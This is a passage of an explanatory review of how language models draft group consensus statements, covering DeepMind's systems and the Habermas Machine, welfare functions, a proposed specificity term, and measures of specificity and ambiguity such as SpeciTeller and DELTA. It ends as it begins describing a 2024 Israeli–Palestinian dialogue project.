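# Rewarding specific and informative wording in AI-written consensus statements

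## What does a consensus-statement generator optimise?

A consensus statement is a short text meant to express a position that the members of a group can endorse. Committees and citizens' assemblies have long written such texts, and since 2022 researchers have also trained language models to write them. Each member types an opinion, a generator model drafts several statements from those opinions, and a second model predicts how strongly each member would agree with each draft. The group then sees the draft with the highest predicted approval.

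Critics fear that this way of choosing favours statements too general to mean much. For example, nearly everyone agrees that taxes should be fair, so a group that endorses that statement has settled very little. One possible remedy is to score drafts on specificity as well as approval. The specificity term would raise the score of drafts that commit their supporters to something and lower the score of drafts that would fit almost any group. Most of the parts for such a system exist, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains or selects a generator with and without the term and then has the group vote on the results.

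### Four people and a smoking ban

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in the UK questions including whether to ban smoking in the home. Four people answered that question. The first thought a ban would be impossible to police, but said people should not smoke near children. The second thought the government should not make such rules inside people's homes. The third wanted smoking banned everywhere, including in homes, because it burdens the health services. The fourth called a ban in private spaces an affront to democracy, but favoured one around children.

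The system used these four paragraphs to produce a statement that supported a ban in public places and opposed one in the home. The four participants then rated the statement on a seven-point scale, answering "somewhat agree" (5), "strongly agree" (7), "somewhat disagree" (3) and "strongly agree" (7). The person who wanted the ban gave the 3.

To produce that statement, participants first wrote their opinions, with five minutes and at most 200 words each. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, then received the question and the opinions in a prompt that presented the task as the work of a citizens' jury, and wrote candidate statements. Each participant rated the candidates for agreement and for quality. The instructions defined quality as a matter of writing, "regardless of how much you may agree with it", and said that a good statement should be clear and coherent and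 should justify its position. Participants rated every candidate twice, and the researchers discarded the ratings of people whose two sets of ratings were too inconsistent, about a third of those who supplied training data.

Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla, that is, trained it further, on candidate statements that participants had rated highly for quality. Their main text puts the cut-off at a mean rating of 6 or more. Their appendix puts it above 5 for the training data and above 6 for the data used to check progress, after a comparison of several thresholds. By the second round, they had 3,880 statements to train on. They left agreement ratings out of the filter so that the generator would keep producing a variety of stances for a later step to choose among.

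Bakker and colleagues used the agreement ratings to train the reward model behind that later step. A reward model learns from human ratings to score texts. Many reward models give a text one score on behalf of everybody, but this one took the question, a single person's opinion and a candidate statement, and returned that person's predicted endorsement, a number for how far they would agree with the statement. It learned from pairs of candidates. If a participant had given one candidate a 6 and another a 3, training pushed the score of the first above the score of the second. The researchers dropped pairs whose ratings were within a point of each other, which left 10,434 pairs for the final version.

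A group needs one number per statement, and a welfare function supplies it by combining the individual ones. Bakker and colleagues used a family of such functions with a single adjustable parameter, α, for the degree of aversion to inequality. For k people with predicted endorsements u₁ to u_k,

W_α(u₁, …, u_k) = [ (1/k) · Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0 this is the plain average, which Bakker and colleagues call utilitarian. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, the k-th root of the product of the scores. As α grows without limit it becomes the minimum, so only the least satisfied person counts; this version is named after the philosopher John Rawls. These rules can favour different statements. For example, if four people rate one statement 7, 7, 7 and 1 and all rate another 5, the first has the higher average, 5.5 to 5, but the second has the higher minimum, 5 to 1.

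The last step is best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, without retraining the generator. Here n was 16 and the score was the average predicted endorsement. For the smoking question, the same fine-tuned generator also produced a statement without the selection step. That statement supported a ban in homes where children are present, and the group rated it 4, 6, 2 and 4. The selected statement had a higher average (5.5 against 4) and a higher minimum (3 against 2). The two measures may often have favoured the same statement, because selecting by the average had already raised the lowest ratings, and Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in ratings when they compared three welfare functions on new groups.

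### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. The system keeps the generator and the personal reward model but replaces the average with a simulated election.

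A group of about five people again writes opinions in private. The generator draws 16 candidates. For each member the reward model, a smaller version of Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters, predicts the order in which that person would rank all 16. It does so from scores trained with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons in which the probability that someone prefers statement a to statement b depends only on the gap between their scores:

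P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

The Schulze method, a voting rule, then combines the predicted rankings. For every pair of candidates, it counts how many rankings put one above the other. Sometimes the majorities form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The rule then compares chains of these victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest victory, and elects a candidate that no rival beats by a stronger chain. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all sixteen.

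The system carries out all the steps so far internally. It runs the procedure several times and shows the participants the winning statement from each run. They rate and rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks a first winner from their actual rankings. The participants then write short critiques of it. The generator uses the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to draft revised statements, the reward model predicts rankings using each person's critique, and the group votes again. Finally, the participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. In the three main cohorts, they preferred the revision 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

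Participants who find a statement empty can say so in their critiques. The generator receives these complaints as text, along with all the others, and they may change the reward model's predictions of how those participants will rank the next drafts. But the system does not convert them into a measure of how much a draft commits anyone to.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later account by several of the same researchers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain the switch from averages to rankings. An average treats the strength of one person's preference as directly comparable with another's, which is doubtful, and it lets participants gain influence by exaggerating. They also report that, when the team removed components one at a time, the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. In the earlier system, by contrast, fine-tuning on high-quality statements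 was associated with a larger gain in agreement over a prompted model (a regression coefficient of 0.40) than the further gain from the selection step (0.12). So filtering for quality without considering agreement did a good deal to raise agreement, though fine-tuning also taught the model the format of the task, and by the second round the statements being filtered had already been selected for predicted approval.

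Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, optimise a statement while generating it. They represent each person by a language model, for instance one prompted with that person's opinion, and define the person's satisfaction with a text as the log-probability that this model assigns to it, summed over its tokens (words or pieces of words). A search procedure builds the statement to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. They report better worst-case scores than the Habermas Machine's. Their definition of satisfaction also bears on general wording, because it gives short, predictable phrasing an initial advantage regardless of people's opinions. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each further token can only lower a statement's total or leave it unchanged.

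### What the quality ratings did

Both DeepMind systems thus collected a human signal other than agreement, and how they used it matters here because a specificity term would be another such signal. The 2022 system used quality ratings only to filter its fine-tuning data. Its reward model learned only from agreement, so the system chose among the 16 candidates by predicted agreement alone. The Habermas Machine also used quality ratings to select the statements its generator learned to imitate. In addition, it used them to train the reward model, through what Tessler and colleagues call an auxiliary classification loss. The model had to learn to predict whether participants had rated a statement's quality high or low, as well as how they would rank the statements. This may shape the features on which the model bases its predictions, but the simulated election still counts only predicted rankings.

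People can distinguish agreement from quality, up to a point. Bakker and colleagues sometimes left a participant's opinion out of the prompt without telling anyone. Excluded participants rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than included participants did on the seven-point scale, while quality ratings differed by only 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero. However, the researchers warn that some raters may have used quality as a proxy for agreement.

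A high-quality statement need not be specific either. The definition of quality given to raters required a statement to justify its position, which counts against a bare platitude, but a well-written paragraph in favour of balance and common sense could meet every part of that definition. Outside raters judged informativeness only afterwards, when they compared the Habermas Machine's statements with those of human mediators, and no such rating was used in the election.

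### Adding a second term

All of these systems fit one general form. Let s be a candidate statement. The generator, or the step that selects among its drafts, should maximise

J(s) = W(û₁(s), …, û_k(s)) + λ · I(s).

Here k is the number of people in the group, and ûᵢ(s) is the predicted endorsement of statement s by person i. The welfare function W combines the k predictions into one approval score. I(s) is a specificity score, which is higher when the statement commits its supporters to more. A penalty on generic wording could replace it, with a minus sign. The weight λ, zero or greater, sets how much approval the objective trades for one unit of specificity, and choosing it is a separate problem. In the systems described so far, λ is zero. The Habermas Machine fits this form only loosely, because its election ranks the candidate statements and doesn't produce a sum to which a specificity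 term could be added.

A specificity term can enter at four points.

The deepest place to apply J is the training reward. The generator would learn to write statements with a high J, making its ordinary output more specific. Neither DeepMind system trained its generator directly against predicted endorsement. Both fine-tuned it on well-rated examples and then used selection to find statements people would approve of. Bakker and colleagues cite work in which selection did as well as direct optimisation or better. Adding a training reward would therefore change these pipelines more than it appears from the formula. It would also give the generator the most opportunity to exploit any flaw in I.

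Best-of-n selection is the easiest place to experiment. One computes J for each of the 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest value. The generator doesn't change, and anyone can adjust λ after training, just as Bakker and colleagues could change the welfare function. But selection can only choose among existing drafts. If all 16 drafts on the smoking question recommend that society strike a sensible balance, no value of λ will produce a rule about children. In the Habermas Machine, the designer would also have to decide how to include specificity in the vote. One could add λ · I(s) to every person's predicted score before turning the scores into rankings, or add one extra ballot that ranks the candidates by specificity. The first option distorts each person's predicted vote, and the second gives a metric the same standing as a person, which some participants would surely resent.

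With a filter, the system drops every candidate below a minimum specificity and chooses among the rest by approval. This threshold replaces λ, and high approval cannot compensate for falling below it. The 2022 system used a quality cut-off in this way to filter training examples, but a specificity filter could also be applied to finished drafts.

Finally, the prompt can ask for a concrete statement or show examples of one. Bakker and colleagues came close to this in one of their comparison models. Its prompt included three worked examples, chosen from statements that were rated above neutral for quality and ranked among the ten best by welfare. Prompting has the advantage of needing no formula for I, but nobody knows how much weight I effectively receives. Blair and Larson complain more generally that when a designer prompts a model to meet a broad aim in its own way, the resulting trade-offs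 stay hidden.

### Why a weaker statement never loses supporters

The case for such a term rests on a logical argument. Suppose five people want a minimum wage of at least £11, £12, £13, £14 and £15 an hour respectively, and each accepts any statement that follows from their own view. The person who wants at least £14 must then accept "at least £12", since any wage of at least £14 is also at least £12. Suppose also that all five think their own figure is fair.

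| Candidate statement | Whose view implies it | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Wages should be fair | everyone's | 5 |
| At least £11 | everyone's | 5 |
| At least £12 | those who want £12 or more | 4 |
| At least £13 | those who want £13 or more | 3 |
| At least £14 | those who want £14 or more | 2 |
| At least £15 | the one who wants £15 | 1 |

The pattern holds for any subject. If statement s implies a weaker statement t, then anyone whose view implies s also has a view that implies t, so replacing s with t can gain supporters but never lose any. No welfare function in the family above falls when someone's endorsement rises, so t always does at least as well as s on approval. No search, however large, will find a specific statement that approval alone ranks above all its weaker versions.

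The statements in the top two rows, "Wages should be fair" and "at least £11", both win all five people's support, but an employer would learn something only from the second. They tie on approval, so without a specificity term the choice between them depends on chance or the generator's habits. Any positive λ breaks the tie in favour of £11 without losing anyone's support. Greater specificity starts to reduce support at £12, where one person drops out.

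The wage views nest inside one another, so everyone can accept the mildest, £11, but not every disagreement has this structure. On the smoking question, one person wanted a ban in homes and others rejected it, so the strongest claim that follows from everyone's view is that there should either be a ban or not. Somebody would reject any more informative answer to that question. The group did have common ground nearby, since two members said they disliked smoking around children and the third, who wanted a ban everywhere, could presumably agree. But to find it, a generator has to change the subject slightly, as either a good mediator or an evasive one might.

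All of this assumes that people endorse whatever follows logically from what they believe. That is an empirical question, and the smoking group gives reason to doubt it. The third participant wanted a ban in all homes, which implies a ban in homes with children, but answered "disagree" to a statement proposing exactly that. The second participant, who had said the government has no right to regulate the home, answered "agree". These are four people's ratings on one question, and ratings are noisy. Still, the third participant's answer makes sense if people respond to what a statement seems to leave out as well as to what it asserts. A proposal to ban smoking where children are present suggests that smoking elsewhere in the home may continue, and someone who wants a complete ban may be rejecting that suggestion.

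Tessler and colleagues also raise the possibility that some participants endorse a group statement because they see it as the fair outcome of a deliberation, rather than because it matches their own view. Such a person might accept "at least £13" while wanting £11, if the group had arrived at that statement fairly. The count in the table would then be too low.

The table only counts how many people endorse each statement, but endorsement also varies in strength. Suppose the five wage-earners find "wages should be fair" true but weak and all rate it 5, while "at least £12" gets a 2 from the person who wanted £11 and a 7 from each of the others. The specific statement then has the higher average rating, 6 to 5, even without a specificity term, though its lowest rating is 2 rather than 5. If people really do mark down empty statements in this way, a system that maximises average approval already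 has some protection against them, and one that maximises the lowest rating has less.

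## How can the specificity of a statement be measured?

To weigh specificity against approval, a system needs I(s), a number for how much a draft commits its supporters to. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have published many measures that look suitable. But these fields use the words "concrete", "specific", "vague" and "ambiguous" inconsistently, as Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. A designer who picks a measure by its name may therefore reward the wrong thing.

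### Four properties that come apart

Concrete words name things that people can see, touch or otherwise sense. Detail is the amount and precision of information in a text. Ambiguity is how far readers disagree, or are unsure, about what a statement implies in particular cases. Finally, statements differ in how many actions they rule out. This last property is the one a consensus system needs, because people who endorse a statement commit to giving up the actions it excludes.

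Here are four invented statements about smoking at home, with rough ratings by eye.

| Statement | Concrete words | Detail | Ambiguity | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may smoke at home. | some | little | low | a great deal |
| From 2028, nobody may smoke a cigarette in a child's bedroom during normal sleeping hours. | many | much | moderate | very little |
| The government may ban cigarettes, cigars and pipes in any kitchen or bedroom, or in none. | many | some | low | nothing the government might do |
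| Rules on tobacco must respect family life. | few | little | high | depends on the reader |

The first statement forbids everything the second forbids and much more. The second adds a date, a product, a room and a time of day, and each addition narrows the ban. A measure of detail would score the second statement higher, though it is weaker. Often, though not always, the more detailed statement is also the more binding one, as when a wage must be "at least £12" rather than "fair".

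Psychologists also distinguish a word's specificity from its concreteness. In *Beyond concreteness*, Bolognesi (2025) defines specificity by a word's place in a hierarchy of categories and repeats an example from the literature on metaphor: "tree" and "black oak" are equally concrete, but "black oak" is more specific, just as "ponder" is more specific than the equally abstract "think". In *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation*, D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias (2026) note that a writer can make a sentence more specific by replacing "software" with "nginx", the name of a particular web server, or by adding when and why to restart it. The second change adds detail without replacing any noun with a more specific one.

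Ambiguity is the easiest of the four to misjudge, because precise-sounding text can be ambiguous. Dong and colleagues give two examples. The first would raise the state pension age from 66 to 68 from 2028, without exception. People may oppose it, but they will agree on what it means. The second would require every new commercial development to reach net-zero carbon emissions by its completion date. It sounds just as exact, but it leaves unclear whether a developer may buy carbon offsets abroad, whether the tenants' emissions count, and whether a block with flats above shops is a commercial development.

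### Averaging the ratings of words

The estimator that takes the least work is a dictionary of concreteness ratings. *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014) gives ratings for 37,058 English words and 2,896 two-word expressions such as "zebra crossing", collected online from more than 4,000 people. According to *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction*, at least 25 people rated each entry from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) by how directly the senses can experience its meaning, and the entry's score is the mean of their ratings. "Banana" scored 5.0 and "glory" 1.45. A statement's score is the average rating of its words. When Dong and colleagues scored a set of policies this way, the dictionary consistently covered more than 85 per cent of the text.

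The method is easy to apply and anyone can check the arithmetic, but the ratings have weaknesses. The instructions told people to consider all the senses, but Brysbaert and colleagues found that raters relied largely on sight and touch. People also rated each word out of context. This works for "apple" and "serendipity", which *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* gives as easy cases. But Bolognesi points to words such as "game" and "side", on which raters diverge sharply because some think of a physical thing and others of an abstraction. The mean then falls in the middle of the scale and represents neither reading. Metaphor is a common cause, since a "field" can be a piece of land or an area of research. Political language is full of such words, so a statement that promises a safety net or a wage floor may be scored as if it described physical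 nets and floors.

Some of this can be fixed. In *CONcreTEXT norms*, Montefinese, Gregori and colleagues (2023) had people rate the concreteness of English and Italian words inside sentences and found the ratings highly reliable, though Bolognesi describes this set as limited in size. *A multimodal transformer-based tool for automatic generation of concreteness ratings across languages* describes a model that produces ratings automatically in several languages. However, better ratings would not fix the problem with averaging. "Everybody may smoke at home" and "Nobody may smoke at home" differ by one word, and that word's concreteness does not indicate which sentence forbids smoking.

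### Trained predictors

SpeciTeller, the standard trained predictor of specificity, scores whole sentences from 0 to 1. Junyi Jessy Li and Ani Nenkova released it in 2015. They trained it mainly on news sentences that people had labelled general or specific, and it relies on features such as sentence length, the share of numbers and capital letters, and how rare the words are.

That output is the probability that a sentence belongs in the "specific" class, not a measure of how specific the sentence is. A model can be almost certain that a moderately specific sentence belongs in that class. Ko, Durrett and Li (2018), in *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction*, found that SpeciTeller's probabilities are distributed quite differently from people's ratings, which mostly lie in the middle of the scale. *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion* (2019) reports a related problem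 with students' talk. To sort remarks into low, medium and high specificity, the researchers used the cut-offs that best matched human labels, which were 0.02 and 0.78, so a remark scoring 0.03 counted as medium. Anyone setting a minimum specificity for drafts would have to find new cut-offs for each kind of text.

Ko and colleagues designed a predictor to work on a new kind of text without needing labels for it. They trained two versions of a network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. Each version receives the same sentence with different random damage, such as deleted words, and training penalises the difference between their predictions. This penalty requires no human labels, so the network can learn from the new, unlabelled text alongside labelled news. A second penalty keeps the mean and spread of the predictions close to those of human ratings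 for news. On tweets, Yelp reviews and film reviews, the average error was between 50 and 68 per cent lower than SpeciTeller's.

To test the predictor, nine paid workers rated about 1,000 sentences from each source on a five-point scale. After the raters who agreed least with the others were excluded, the consistency of the ratings (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.68 to 0.70, close to the 0.72 that experts had reached on news. So people seem to share a notion of detail in everyday prose. However, the raters judged sentences out of context, and their ratings of detail don't measure what a sentence would commit a group to.

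More recent evidence on new domains is discouraging. D'Antonio and colleagues applied two predictors to about 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia and from the documentation of the software tools GitHub, Ansible and Python. One was SpeciTeller, unchanged, and the other was a later version of the predictor by Ko and colleagues, adapted separately to each source. If both measured the same property, they would rank the same sentences in roughly the same order. The table gives SpeciTeller's rank correlation with the adapted predictor, and then with the number of words and symbols in the sentence. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

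| Source | SpeciTeller and the adapted predictor | SpeciTeller and sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.510 | 0.754 |
| Python reference | 0.443 | 0.242 |
| GitHub documentation | 0.070 | 0.417 |
| Ansible documentation | −0.066 | 0.312 |

On Wikipedia, SpeciTeller's ranking is closer to a ranking by length than to the other predictor's. On the GitHub and Ansible texts, the two predictors hardly agree, and removing fragments and adjusting for length didn't fix this. Part of the disagreement may come from the software, because the other predictor's original 2019 model was unavailable and the later version did much worse than the published figures even on the original test data. On tweets, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.469, against a published 0.676. The study is therefore better evidence about SpeciTeller, and about how badly one can go wrong with an available tool,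 than about the best predictor someone could build.

The same study also includes a small selection experiment that resembles using a specificity term. A generator rewrote each of 60 sentences three times, with an instruction to make it more specific, less specific or neither. A predictor then chose one of the three rewrites, and one author judged, without seeing any scores, whether it had changed as requested. With Gemma's rewrites, the first rewrite succeeded 71.7 per cent of the time and SpeciTeller's choice 83.3 per cent, a gain of 11.7 points (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 21.7). With GPT-OSS-120B's rewrites, the gain was 5.0 points and the interval included zero. The Gemma gain came mostly from requests for more specificity, the direction a consensus system would want, where it was 33.3 points over just 18 sentences. So a crude predictor may help to choose among versions of one sentence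 even if its scores mean little across different texts. A group's statement would be a harder test, since drafts can differ in the positions they take as well as in wording.

In one of the study's hand-edited sentences, appending the repeated phrase "such as such as" and the string "02d 23h 58m 59s" to an example about computer uptime raised the SpeciTeller score from 0.277 to 0.595.

### Language models as judges

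A designer can give a language model a rubric and ask it to grade a draft's specificity, instead of training a predictor. This requires no labelled sentences and only one query per draft, and unlike a word list, a model can take account of negation and context. D'Antonio and colleagues gave four models a scale from "very vague or very general" (1) to "very specific or highly concrete" (5). Their rubric defined specificity as the presence of details such as versions, file paths, commands, numbers and identifiable entities.

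Three people without special expertise graded the same 80 sentences, half from GitHub and half from Ansible. Their combined grades correlated with those of the four models at 0.35 to 0.65 on the Ansible sentences and at 0.59 to 0.67 on the GitHub ones. SpeciTeller reached 0.48 on Ansible and 0.72 on GitHub. The largest model had no consistent advantage over the smaller ones. The comparison may overstate SpeciTeller's performance, because the researchers picked sentences from the top, middle and bottom of its range, which tends to raise a correlation. The human graders also often disagreed, which limits how closely any estimator can match their grades. Agreement between pairs of graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.20 to 0.30 for Ansible and 0.07 to 0.49 for GitHub.

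A rubric can define specificity as something other than a count of details, but that definition needs as much scrutiny as any formula. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) used GPT-4o to grade the specificity of arguments. GPT-4o arranged each argument as a tree, with the main thesis at the root and more specific supporting points branching from it, and scored the argument by the length of its longest branch. Some of one model's high-scoring arguments scored well because they included counter-arguments that defended the opposite value. A consensus statement that gives every side a paragraph could therefore score well while committing its supporters to less. Nair and Wang also warn that the judge's own biases may inflate specificity scores.

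Rubrics can nevertheless predict disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, who had a language model use a rubric to grade the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A randomly chosen contract that later ended in dispute had a worse grade than a randomly chosen undisputed one about three times out of four (an AUC of roughly 0.75). Hall and Paschal built their rubric by hand for prediction markets, whereas a consensus system takes questions on anything from prisons to childcare.

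### DELTA: disagreement about cases

Dong and colleagues propose DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity), which measures how ambiguous a statement is when people apply it. A varied group of raters reads a set of statements on one subject and judges which concrete cases each statement permits. The more the raters disagree about a statement, the more ambiguous it is.

For every statement and case, each rater answers whether the statement permits the case and whether it prohibits it. Raters answer both questions because many statements don't address many cases, even though the two answers should logically be opposites. Suppose a school's policy is that "students cannot use AI for their homework", and a student uses AI to quiz herself on course material. The policy clearly doesn't prohibit this, but a rater may be reluctant to say that it permits it. With only one question,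 the rater would have to treat the case as permitted or prohibited, and the result would depend on which question the researcher had chosen.

Let q be 1 if the rater says the statement permits the case and 0 otherwise, and let q′ be 1 if the rater says it prohibits the case. The rater's judgment is

x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2.

A rater who answers "permitted, not prohibited" gets x = 1, and one who answers the opposite gets x = 0. Answering no to both questions, or yes to both, gives x = 0.5, so the score is the same for a statement that doesn't address the issue as for one that contradicts itself.

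Next comes the mean of the judgments across raters, x̄. If we read each x as the probability that the rater would rule in favour of the case, then two raters picked at random would give conflicting rulings with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄). This is at most one half, when rulings are as unpredictable as a coin toss, so Dong and colleagues double it to obtain a scale from 0 to 1:

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄).

They then split d exactly into two parts. With ℓ raters, whose judgments x₁ to x_ℓ have variance s²,

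d = (4/ℓ) · Σₖ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s².

The first part, within-rater, grows when individual readers can't tell what the statement implies, and the second, between-rater, grows when readers reach different conclusions.

For example, if four raters give judgments of 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, the mean is 0.625 and d = 4 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.9375. Only the last rater contributes to the within-rater part, which is (4/4) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance of the four judgments is 0.171875, so the between-rater part is 0.6875, and the two parts add up to 0.9375. Because each x can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the within-rater part always equals the share of raters who gave 0.5, here one in four. If all four had given 0.5, d would be 1 and the between-rater part would be zero, because they would all agree that the text doesn't settle the matter.

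A statement's DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases. Dong and colleagues stress that scores are comparable only between statements tested in the same set-up, with the same pool of cases and raters. This is not a problem when choosing among sixteen drafts on a single question. It is a problem when using one weight λ for all questions, because 0.1 on the DELTA scale may mean something different on smoking than on wages.

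### The simulated version

Human raters cost money and are too slow for a live deliberation. In the study described below, each participant received $6 for judging 20 cases against two policies, so scoring one policy with 30 raters cost $90 in participants' pay. Dong and colleagues therefore also built LLM-DELTA, in which language models write the cases and take the place of the human raters.

GPT-5 writes the cases by taking two statements at a time and inventing three realistic scenarios that comply with the first but violate the second. Statements in a set tend to have similar aims, so this pushes the model towards the details on which they differ. One case, for a question about reducing prison numbers, was a legal presumption against prison sentences shorter than twelve months.

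GPT-5 also writes descriptions of the raters, ten at a time, in pairs with opposed interests, and then adds four sentences to each. Dong and colleagues introduced this extra step because a model that only adopts an identity and answers yes or no tends to give too narrow a range of responses. The descriptions can fail to match the setting of the question. For the question about prisons, which came from a British experiment, one rater was a 67-year-old homeowner in Oakland County, Michigan, who wanted any savings to appear on her property tax bill.

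A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answers the two questions for every rater in every case. The researchers switched off its reasoning mode because reasoning tends to collapse the spread of answers that the score depends on. A stronger judge could therefore be worse at simulating a group of raters.

With 30 raters, 60 cases and two questions, scoring one statement takes 3,600 queries. Scoring 16 drafts takes 57,600, compared with 16 for a rubric judge. Smaller designs may be enough. For the university policies described next, about 8 raters and 15 cases, or 240 queries per statement, produced almost the same ranking as the full set (an average correlation above 0.9). But this only shows that a subset agrees with the pool it came from. If GPT-5 never generated some kind of case, a larger sample of its cases won't include it.

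### Does it match human disagreement?

To test whether the simulation matches real people, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 possible university policies on speech about harm and violence. The policies ranged from platitudes such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a rule modelled on the American legal test for incitement, which covers only speech that aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. They also paraphrased 20 real campus controversies to use as cases, including a professor who displayed a pro-police flag on his office door and nine students who staged an unapproved protest over their university's Covid reopening plan.

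Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each policy. Their instructions were to act like a referee and apply the policy as written, whatever they thought of the policy or the speech. The researchers then compared the resulting human DELTA scores with four automatic measures.

| Measure | Relation to the human DELTA ranking |
|---|---|
| LLM-DELTA | Spearman correlation of 0.48 |
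| Language-model judges, rating ambiguity directly | weak |
| Language-model judges, rating likely disagreement | poor |
| Average word concreteness, reversed | little |

The judges' scores were averages over three models, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The instructions for rating disagreement described the idea behind DELTA at length, gave worked examples and told the judges to imagine borderline scenarios before answering. Imagining disagreement in the abstract evidently worked less well than working through the cases one rater at a time.

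Still, Dong and colleagues themselves call the 0.48 correlation moderate. The simulated ranking accounts for about 23% of the variation in the human one (0.48² ≈ 0.23). The correlation is also based on 20 policies in a single subject area. If we treat those policies as a sample of possible policies, the usual approximation gives an interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.75. Nobody has compared simulated with human scores for AI-written consensus statements. Dong and colleagues ran LLM-DELTA on statements from the Habermas Machine to test whether ambiguity is associated with agreement, but they had no human ratings of cases to check those scores against.

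### A test with misleading wording

The second test contrasts how specific a statement sounds with how people apply it. It uses two statements. Statement A sounds vague, but two groups with different outlooks happen to read it the same way. Statement B sounds concrete but depends on a term that the groups interpret differently. Dong and colleagues based their version on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. In an invented example, "the head of state should be one of us" sounds vague, though everyone might take it to mean an Australian citizen. "The head of state must hold a democratic mandate" sounds concrete, but some Australians would say a president chosen by parliament meets this requirement, while others would insist on a popular vote.

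The researchers then choose four cases to produce this pattern of judgments, where "yes" means that the group finds the case consistent with the statement:

| Case | A, group 1 | A, group 2 | B, group 1 | B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes |

When the two groups are the same size, the mean judgment for statement A is always 1 or 0, so its DELTA score is 0. The mean for statement B is 0.5 in every case, so its score is 1. Dong and colleagues expanded this pattern to 20 statements, 32 cases and 30 simulated raters. LLM-DELTA ranked the ten type A statements as the ten least ambiguous. Both kinds of direct judge ranked the 20 statements in nearly the reverse order.

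The researchers caution that they designed the test to expose the judges' weakness, and they don't claim that LLM-DELTA would pass a test designed against it. The test is also partly circular, because they wrote the rater descriptions so that the groups would agree about A and split over B, and LLM-DELTA then polled those raters. The result shows that a confident tone and regulatory vocabulary can lead a capable model to call a divisive statement clear, but not how often drafts mislead judges in ordinary use. A generator trained to score well with such a judge could easily learn that tone.

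### Why low ambiguity doesn't prove content

DELTA measures disagreement, so a statement can score well when raters agree that it is empty. The formula implies that if all raters say a statement permits every case, x̄ is 1 for each case and the score is 0, the best possible. A statement that all raters say prohibits every case also scores 0, so the score doesn't reflect how much a statement rules out.

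Platitudes can score at either end of the scale, depending on how raters judge cases the statement doesn't address. Participants in the speech study had to assume that the policy they were rating was the only one in effect. One participant might reason that a commitment to truth forbids nothing and therefore permits everything, while another might answer that it neither permits nor prohibits a flag on an office door. The platitude scores 0 if everyone reasons the first way and 1 if everyone reasons the second way.

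But the raters' answers do contain the missing information. Suppose each of the five wage-earners, whose minimums run from £11 to £15 in steps of £1, takes "fair" to mean their own minimum. The cases are five employers who pay £10, £11.50, £12.50, £13.50 and £14.50.

| Statement | DELTA score | Employers that all five raters say it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Employers may pay what they like | 0 | 0 of 5 |
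| Wages should be fair | 0.64 | 1 of 5 |
| At least £11 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| At least £14 | 0 | 4 of 5 |

The DELTA score separates "fair" from the other three statements but doesn't distinguish among those three. The count in the last column ranks the two wage floors correctly and puts the free-for-all at the bottom. It also shows that "fair" commits this group to no more than "at least £11" does, because everybody agrees only that £10 is too little. A designer could use the count as I(s), perhaps requiring agreement from nine raters in ten instead of all of them, and keep the DELTA score as a separate check on clarity. Dong and colleagues didn't propose or test this, and it would depend heavily on the choice of cases. If someone added twenty employers who all pay less than £10, "at least £11" would rule out 21 of 25 and "at least £14" would rule out 24, so the two would look almost equally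 demanding. The cases therefore have to come from the range over which the group disagrees.

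## Does seeking agreement make statements vaguer?

If people accept whatever follows from their own views, a weaker statement never has fewer supporters than a stronger one. We can't infer from this how often real attempts to find agreement end in weak statements. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, raised the problem after helping Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements in 2024, during the war in Gaza. They wrote that people on opposed sides usually agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on specific or prescriptive ones. A method that relies only on agreement may therefore favour statements too bland to be useful, for example as the basis of a peace agreement. They called for an automatic measure of concreteness or blandness that could be combined with a bridging score, which measures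 agreement across opposed groups.

### What the peacebuilders agreed on

The project ran from April to July 2024 in partnership with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. About 120 people from all three groups then held a joint one.

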